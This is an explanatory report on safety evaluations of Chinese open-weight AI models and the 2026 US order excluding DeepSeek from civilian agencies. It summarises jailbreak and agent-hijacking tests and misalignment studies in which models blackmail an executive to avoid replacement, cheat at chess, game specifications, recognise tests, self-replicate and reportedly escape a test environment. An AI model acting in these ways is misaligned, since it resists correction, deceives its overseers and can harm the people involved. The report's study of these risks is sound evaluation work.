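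Amodei gave no score and didn't say which DeepSeek model he meant, though it was probably R1. He runs a competing company and argued for tighter chip controls in the same interview. But his claim was fairly modest, since he told ChinaTalk that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He was describing a missing safeguard, which matters only if the model can give useful information to someone who wants to do harm.

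R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of Remler's study for CNAS. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, so R1's performance was not unusual for a good reasoning model of the time. A high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could use the model's answers to do laboratory work.

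Cisco's test, which Virginia's governor cited in his ban, covered a wider range of harmful requests. The company published it on 31 January, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each model and counted how often the program got an answer. The test cost less than $50 in total, according to Cisco.

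| Model | Developer | Weights | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

Most of these figures come from ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*, which gives 26% for Claude. That is probably an error, because Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36%, and SecurityWeek reported figures between 36% and 96% for every model except R1 and o1.

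R1 came last, refusing none of the 50 prompts, but Llama refused only two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five American models answered between 26% and 96% of the requests, and two of OpenAI's own models answered 26% and 86%. Someone who knew only that a model was American could have predicted very little about its safeguards.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safeguards. ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence for this. Cisco also recommended that companies buy separate protective software, which it sells.

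Later in 2025, two American groups tested R1 for misalignment, which Anthropic's biology test and Cisco's jailbreaks had not covered. In February, Palisade Research told several models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Without any hint from the researchers, R1 tried to cheat in 11% of its games and o1-preview in 37%.

In June Anthropic published a staged test in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. R1 tried to blackmail the executive in 79% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 in 96%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't predict how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. But they can be used to compare models, and R1 behaved much like its American competitors.

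*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests more broadly for cheating, where a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Across eight environments, Grok 4 cheated most and Claude models least, and both come from American companies. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of cheating by between 32% and 170%. DeepSeek used this method to train R1, and American companies used it to train their own reasoning models. The training method therefore seems to predict cheating better than the developer's country does.

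### DeepSeek's own safety report

DeepSeek published its results in September 2025, when *Nature* printed the R1 paper. An appendix compares R1 alone with R1 behind the filter DeepSeek uses on its hosted service.

The filter first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with 11 written standards, and it can withdraw the answer if V3 finds a breach. These standards mean the filter can both block dangerous advice and enforce Chinese censorship. One forbids advice on making weapons, drugs or controlled biochemicals. Others require answers to comply with local policies and laws, and forbid teaching people to get round network restrictions.

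To measure R1's safety, DeepSeek's researchers wrote 560 questions in Chinese about discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics, and translated them into English. GPT-4o graded the answers to all 1,120. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions without the filter and 8.5% with it. The rates for the American models were 22.0% for GPT-4o, 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% for o1. o1's rate was low partly because it refused half the questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, gave unsafe answers to 13.8%.

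The American rates include the effect of any filters those companies use, so it is fair to compare them with the 8.5% rate for DeepSeek's app, which is about as good as o1's. A company that downloads R1 and adds no filter gets the 25.2% rate. Guo and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a filter like DeepSeek's.

The results give some support to Cisco's guess about training. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions, and DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model. Training R1 to reason may have made it less cautious, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

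R1's worst result was on HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used. R1 scored 35% for safety without the filter and 89.3% with it. The researchers blamed R1's willingness to answer copyright questions, for example by writing out song lyrics. That can't be the whole explanation if they used the standard set of text prompts, because only about a quarter of those prompts concern copyright and R1 failed 65%.

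DeepSeek's safety report covers what R1 will say, including in other languages and under jailbreaks. It does not test whether R1 gives a person much more help with a weapon than a library would, how well R1 can hack, or whether it would deceive its users.

### Why open weights change the question

The developer of a closed model can still act after discovering a problem. If people find a way to get pathogen advice from GPT-5, for example, OpenAI can add a filter, close the accounts involved or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do all of this on its hosted service, but not on servers where other people run R1. American cloud companies could stop offering R1 if somebody found a serious danger in it, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

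Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. If testers find that an open-weight model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, that result applies only to the unmodified model. An attacker with modest technical skill can use nearly all of the model's ability, so the most important question for open-weight models is how much harm that ability could do.

This is true wherever the developer is based. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version fell short of the level the company classes as "High" risk. This was a sensible test for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

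Amodei thinks people make too much of the difference between open and closed models. He told ChinaTalk that the most important thing is how powerful a model is, and that a weak model isn't concerning either way. He is right about weak models, but developers can misjudge a model's power at release, and users may make it more capable afterwards with better tools and further training. A company that underestimates a model can correct the mistake if the model is closed, but nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it.

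### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To turn many test scores into a single gap, CAISI used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

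chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

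DeepSeek's own figures suggest a much smaller gap. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Olympiad science questions (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
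| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine tests, all four in mathematics and science. It fell well behind on the last three in the table, which do not appear in DeepSeek's report. The size of the overall gap depended partly on CAISI's decision to give each subject equal weight, which meant that one set of abstract puzzles could count for as much as all the mathematics.

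CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps the tasks secret, so outsiders can't check that result. But V4 Pro also fell behind on the abstract puzzles, which come from an independent foundation that keeps them private too. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, and DeepSeek's for the kinds of problems in public tests.

Other estimates fall on both sides. The translation of Remler's study published in Huxiu puts the Chinese lag at 3 to 12 months. UK AISI's cyber tests, described earlier, matched V4 Pro with an American model only five months older.

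An eight-month gap isn't very reassuring about dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as "High" risk for biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and put extra filters around it. If CAISI is right, by April 2026 anyone could download a model of similar general ability, V4 Pro, and run it without those filters. V4 Pro may be weaker than GPT-5 in biology. CAISI's report doesn't show whether it is, because its science tests mix biology with chemistry and physics, with no separate score for biology.

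### GLM-5.2: hacking, hijacking and biology

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In an assessment published a month later, CAISI said it thought the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its general ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. In hacking, where misuse is easiest to imagine, it trailed by about four months, with ability close to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

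The strongest closed models were still well ahead. In a test called ExploitBench, a model tries to build a working attack from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking surprisingly well. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, trying 31 publicly known attacks and keeping the most effective one for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. Less than a year earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions.

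Publicly known attacks are the easiest to prepare for. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. Even so, a Chinese company had largely fixed the weakness that seemed most worrying in 2025.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. When CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, it refused most of them, even under a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It is hard to write a rule for refusing such tasks, because security professionals do the same work legitimately and criminals can leave out their motive.

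GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how useful they would be. CAISI also tested the American models with their makers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any filters. This fairly reflects what users of each model would get, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

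Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, although it had joined the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated network attack

CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 together. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch, when Moonshot still offered the model only as a hosted service.

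Their most realistic test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

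With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten separate times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company, whose security staff might notice the first one. The simulation had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that the designers knew would work. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

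On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so small differences on this test don't mean much. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. For the comparison, the testers switched off the American models' outer filters, which ordinary customers can't do.

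Moonshot has since published K3's weights, TechInformed reported. The company had a commercial reason to let others run the model. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3's size limits who can run it. Even at half a byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so a criminal would need to rent or steal several very expensive servers.

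The order of events matters more than K3's scores. The governments published their findings four days before the deadline for a release that nobody could reverse. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned Moonshot, but the company would still have decided whether to go ahead.

Newer models soon overtook K3. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one widely used ranking by mid-September. Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, with better coding and agent skills, in August. CAISI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of either model.

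### What the reports stopped measuring

In 2025 CAISI scored both DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking for Party narratives. The three reports of 2026 contain no such score.

| What the testers measured | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
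| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Yes | No | Yes | Hacking only |
| Party narratives | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misalignment | No | No | No | No |

CAISI did not announce that propaganda no longer mattered, and it may have run the propaganda tests and kept the scores private. The White House plan of July 2025 asked it to study Chinese models' political alignment and to publish results "as appropriate". The testers also called the K3 report preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had restricted which tests they could run. They produced the report with a British institute that has no instruction to look for Communist Party talking points.

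The models' growing ability is another likely reason for the change. In 2025 DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking than American models, so their politics could seem like the more distinctive problem. Hacking ability is more urgent to measure than politics now that a downloadable model can sometimes take over a small network by itself.

The published federal evidence on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 covers properties that testers can measure in any model. A hospital could use the hijacking results to choose between GLM-5.2 and an American model without having any opinion about the Chinese government. But CAISI still treated origin as important, since it chose Chinese models for these reports and drew separate trend lines for China and the United States.

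### Chinese work on frontier risk

Chinese researchers test for many of the same dangers. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the tools to copy themselves onto a computer and told them to do it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 50%. Because the models were told to copy themselves, the test measured a capability that would matter if a model escaped control, not a tendency to escape.

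Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. An accompanying technical report described tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Yellow lines served as early warnings, and red lines marked unacceptable risks. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and the testers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed it for biology and chemistry. The laboratory also develops models, so it has some stake in the results, but its tests covered misalignment, which CAISI's public reports on Chinese models leave out.

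DeepSeek has disclosed less. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company had privately tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability. DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Outsiders can't judge from this statement how well any particular model did.

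The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had one by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

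The 3.6% figure makes Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and did not apply one version's results to another, so a developer that thoroughly tests its main model and releases six smaller copies gets credit for testing one model in seven. The firm warned that it had measured disclosure and that companies may test in private. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major models. The finding about frontier models is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how small versions are counted.

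China's government has described the danger in terms similar to those used in Britain and the United States. On 14 September 2026 it published a new version of its AI safety framework, which a national standards committee wrote under the supervision of the internet regulator. The framework warns that models may acquire resources without permission, bypass safety controls, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. SemiAnalysis reads it as imposing no binding duties based on a model's capability. China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, so a developer can face strict checks on what its chatbot says about Xi Jinping without any check on whether its model can help make a virus.

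### Misalignment and other gaps in the government tests

None of the government reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 measured misalignment. CAISI tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent, but not whether the agent would pursue an unintended goal when nobody was attacking it. Many models falsify their results to finish a task, and a model could do this even if it passed every hijacking test.

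In the clearest real example of this danger, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that this happened on American chips in an American data centre. It also cited research that UK AISI published the same week, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. Chinese agents also deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests that Reuters reported that autumn, according to The Indian Express.

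CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 discussed dangerous biology, but not whether its advice would work. It also did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, the version a determined attacker would use. Neither the 2026 reports nor the 2025 report describes a search for backdoors.

CAISI is well placed to fill some of these gaps. It ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could record their written reasoning, examine their internal workings and retrain them to see what they could do without safeguards. Outside testers can rarely do this with closed American models, so Chinese models with open weights are easier to check in this respect.

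However, testers may soon be unable to rely on good behaviour in staged scenarios. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research laboratory's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

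## The 2026 federal exclusion order and related legislation

In early 2025 each federal agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek. On 25 June 2025 members of both parties proposed one rule for the whole government, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have shut out AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Congress did not pass it that year, but in December it restricted DeepSeek on defence and intelligence systems. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an older purchasing law to order the company's products out of civilian agencies.

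### The No Adversarial AI Act

John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House committee on China, sponsored the bill in the House. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in the Senate. The bill would have required the government to publish and update a list of AI developed by companies in the four countries or under their control. It would have barred agencies from buying or using anything on the list, except for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. These exceptions would have allowed CAISI to continue evaluating Chinese models.

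According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, the bill would also have let a company get off the list by showing that its product did not come from a foreign adversary. DeepSeek could hardly do that while it stayed in China, however well its models resisted hijacking or jailbreaks. The procedure would mainly have helped a company listed by mistake, or one that had moved abroad and changed owners.

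The bill would at least have treated all Chinese developers alike. But it would also have barred agencies from running a small Chinese model on an isolated computer, where no one in China could read what their staff typed.

Agencies made little use of DeepSeek before the order. FedScoop reported that the Department of Agriculture had recorded only one attempt to access it since January 2025, and that the department's filter had blocked it. A former Treasury official said Treasury's supply-chain rules would have kept DeepSeek out anyway. White House staff had also informally asked a number of agencies whether anyone was using it, and a former White House AI official said nothing significant came of the exercise.

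### The December 2025 provisions

Congress put its restrictions on DeepSeek into the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems, subject to waivers.

The same law contains the yearly intelligence authorisation, which has its own DeepSeek provision. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the provision bans "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing the application, including from systems that contractors run. Intelligence agencies may still use DeepSeek for national security purposes and research if they take steps to reduce the risk.

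The phrase "application or service" in the intelligence provision describes DeepSeek's chatbot well but is a poor description of a file of weights that an analyst runs on an agency's own computer, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the provision doesn't cover the weights. The defence provision more plainly covers them, because it refers to AI that DeepSeek developed.

### How a FASCSA order works

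Neither provision applied to civilian agencies such as the Treasury or the Department of Agriculture. The administration turned to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) for those agencies. Congress passed it after the government's trouble with Kaspersky to give officials a standing procedure for excluding a supplier, so they wouldn't need a new law each time.

The procedure begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. The council's final rule sets out how it investigates suppliers and recommends orders (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). Foreign control of a company is one factor it considers, along with a product's security and its access to government data.

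If the council recommends an order, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to respond. The recommendation then goes to three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or reject it, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The government publishes the orders but keeps the council's recommendations private, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports an order.

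The company can appeal within 60 days to the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided the Kaspersky case. The court may set aside an order that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record, though part of that record may be classified. DHS must review its orders within a year and annually after that. A supplier could use the review to show that it has fixed a security flaw, but DeepSeek can't change the Chinese laws that apply to it.

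FASCSA orders apply to private companies through their federal contracts. An interim rule in the Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), created the necessary clauses, and agencies had to include them in new contracts from December 2023. There were no orders to enforce for almost two years after that.

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first FASCSA order in September 2025, banning intelligence agencies from buying or using products from Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, then removed Acronis products from its online store. The order shows that FASCSA can be used against a company from a friendly country. But as the National Law Review pointed out, the order didn't include a reason, so it doesn't show what such a company would have to do to be banned.

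In early 2026, the administration also threatened an American AI company, Anthropic, with a supply-chain label after a dispute over the limits it places on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing his department to call the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Axios complained that DeepSeek was getting better treatment than Anthropic. That was somewhat unfair, because the December law had already restricted DeepSeek on defence and intelligence systems, but no government-wide order yet kept it out of civilian agencies.

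### Order 2026-01

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026. DHS made it public on 19 October and published it in the Federal Register the next day, 88 days after he signed it.

Most reports say he signed the order on 24 July. The signed copy, printed as an appendix to the notice, lists that day as its original release date, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* gives 26 July, but both are almost certainly mistakes.

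Mullin ordered agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from all purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove those products from their computer systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both instructions took effect immediately. They don't apply to agencies' national security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence.

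DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", and most of its reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to companies' infrastructure. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* quotes the warning that the sign-up process for "DeepSeek-hosted instances" collects personal information and may let the company track users. Federal employees or suppliers might also type in sensitive material, which China could combine with public data to produce "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

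Officials made the same case for the device bans in 2025. As CyberScoop observed, some of these concerns could also apply to American models, though the concern about Chinese law could not.

DHS had much less support for its claim about the models themselves. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, DHS wrote that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. That research concerned the app, not the models, so CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack would have been much better evidence.

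DHS also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CAISI's tests partly support this warning, but all language models produce inaccurate content, so the warning needs a comparison with other models.

### Exceptions and the contractor's three days

An agency that needs a DeepSeek product can ask to keep it or request more time to remove it. It must explain why, for example because removal would disrupt a critical function, and describe how it would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, evaluates each request and answers in writing, ExecutiveGov reported. CISA can also help agencies that lack the skills to comply. In the meantime, DHS encouraged them to watch their network traffic and look for signs of data leaving.

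Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, so the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. If a software supplier told an agency in late October that its product ran on a modified copy of R1, the agency could no longer request an exception unless DHS was willing to accept a late request.

The order may require immediate work from a company whose civilian contract contains the FASCSA clause, as the law firm Wiley explains in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or a subcontractor supplied the government with anything the order covers, or used it to do the contracted work. If the company finds something, it must report it within three business days.

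For the inquiry, the contract clause requires a company to look through the information it already has, but not to commission an audit. The inquiry covers only the company's work for the government, so if its marketing staff use DeepSeek to write slogans for private customers, the clause doesn't require the company to report that.

### The defence and intelligence orders

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued orders excluding DeepSeek. The law firm Crowell & Moring compared them with Mullin's order in *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The government posted the defence and intelligence orders in a spreadsheet on its contracting website. Neither gives any details of why it excludes DeepSeek, so Mullin's order is the only one of the three whose reasoning the public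 can examine.

The civilian order is also the broadest, because it includes products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". One would expect the opposite, since a compromised model could do more harm at a spy agency than at an agency that runs national parks. The civilian order could bar the park service from using an American company's product based on a modified R1, while the defence order allowed the Pentagon to use it.

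Military and intelligence agencies may have less need for a broad order because they vet software more strictly, and the December provisions still apply to them. The three definitions may also differ simply because separate groups of lawyers wrote them.

### A contractor's three ways of using DeepSeek

For example, the Environmental Protection Agency, a civilian agency, might hire an American company to sort public comments on proposed rules, with the FASCSA clause in the contract. The company could use DeepSeek's app, run the original weights on a server in Virginia, or buy a product from another American company that has retrained a copy of the weights and runs it in the United States.

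| | DeepSeek's app | Original weights, US server | US product on modified weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the civilian order apply? | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| Text and account data go to China | Yes | No | No |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Yes, on an iPhone | No | No |
| Malware or weaknesses in the model | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Inaccurate or biased answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps fewer |

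The order fits the threat posed by the app. The comments may be public, but an employee could easily paste in a confidential draft of the agency's reply, and the app would send it to a server in China.

It is less clear whether the order covers the weights in Virginia. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı*, a Turkish account of the order, points out that DHS doesn't separately mention agencies or contractors that run DeepSeek's models on their own servers. DHS's warning about personal data covers only the copies DeepSeek hosts, but its instruction to remove DeepSeek products has no such limit, and weights that DeepSeek trained and published are a DeepSeek product in any ordinary sense. Tamindir reports that The Register, a technology news site, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the order as covering copies hosted in the United States.

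None of the data threats exist on the Virginia server. Malware is possible in principle, because some older weight formats can run code when loaded, but DeepSeek published R1 in a format designed to hold only numbers, along with a few short program files that anyone can read. A hidden behaviour in the weights would be much harder to find. The more likely danger is that someone outside DeepSeek plants instructions in a public comment and the model follows them. The contractor could limit the damage by giving the model no access to email or the web.

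Of these, the American product fits the order's wording most clearly, since DHS explicitly included third-party products, but the order's reasons apply to it least. DeepSeek receives no text and may not know that the product exists. The American company may also have removed much of the political slant, as Perplexity tried to do with R1 1776. The remaining risk is that a weakness in the original weights survived retraining. This is a real possibility, and testing the finished product would be a better way to check for it than relying on the order.

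### How far "developed using DeepSeek" reaches

In 2017 DHS exempted Kaspersky code inside other companies' products from its ban, and Congress then banned that code too. DHS's DeepSeek order covered DeepSeek inside other companies' products from the start.

There's a good argument for covering modified copies. If the order applied only to products with DeepSeek's name, a reseller could rename R1 and sell it to the government. Agencies would also have trouble judging whether a supplier's retraining had made any difference. When researchers compressed a retrained R1, its refusals came back, which suggests that a supplier could sincerely but wrongly believe its retraining had worked.

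Moussouris thinks the order goes too far, because hosting a model in the United States removes most of the risks of using Chinese servers. She is right about the data risks, which make up most of DHS's case. DHS could have written a narrower rule, for example by exempting American-hosted copies that pass CAISI's hijacking tests. Under the order, a supplier of a modified copy has to persuade an agency to request an exception.

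The same government's lawyers were more lenient with TikTok that July, when they decided that the American version no longer counted as ByteDance's. An American company that hosts and retrains R1 has made much the same changes as TikTok's new operators. ByteDance still owns part of the TikTok venture, whereas DeepSeek need not own any of the company hosting R1. The lawyers didn't contradict Mullin, because the two rules are worded differently. But if retraining and American servers are enough to deal with the danger from an app on millions of phones, it's difficult to see why they should make no difference for a chatbot.

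The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could cover much more than modified copies. According to Tamindir, The Register found it unclear whether the phrase refers to products that call DeepSeek's API or to every program written with a DeepSeek model's help. ITPro reads it broadly, as a ban on any technology built with the help of the company's models. On that reading, an agency would have to remove a payroll system because a programmer had asked DeepSeek to fix a bug in it. The ban would add little protection, since the agency could inspect the resulting code like any other.

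Distillation raises a similar problem. If an American company trains Meta's Llama on answers from R1, the resulting model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but the company has clearly used DeepSeek to develop it, so the order probably applies. It would then cover even the less censored model that CTGT distilled from DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

Companies may not know which AI models are in the products they sell. The Register noted that an agency could be using DeepSeek through a routing service such as OpenRouter without realising it. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the breadth of the order "raises some significant questions" about tracing where software comes from. She thought the government would struggle to make such requirements clear and technically enforceable. The contract clause requires no audit, so a supplier may be able to comply without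 finding out which model its subcontractor used.

### Restrictions on other Chinese companies

The order names only DeepSeek. CyberScoop pointed out that national security officials have also worried about Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026 the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing Anthropic's technology through distillation to make Kimi K3, according to The Insider, a Russian news site.

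The contractor in the example could therefore stop using DeepSeek's app, paste the same comments into Moonshot's hosted service in Beijing, and still comply with the order, though other rules in its contract might forbid this. If the danger lies in Chinese servers and Chinese law, as DHS argued, an order against one company leaves most of that danger in place. The No Adversarial AI Act would have addressed this, but it would also have banned harmless uses of Chinese weights.

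From 19 October, the day DHS revealed its order, the General Services Administration required contractors to protect government data that language models process. ExecutiveGov reported that contractors may not sell the data or use it to train models or inform advertising. These requirements apply equally to American and Chinese chatbots. They offer less protection against a foreign government, because a contract can't stop the Chinese government from demanding data on a server in China.

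The administration had held back from a harsher measure a few weeks before Mullin signed. On 17 June, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the government was delaying action against companies it considered national security risks to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The blacklist was presumably the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American companies' sales to the firms on it.

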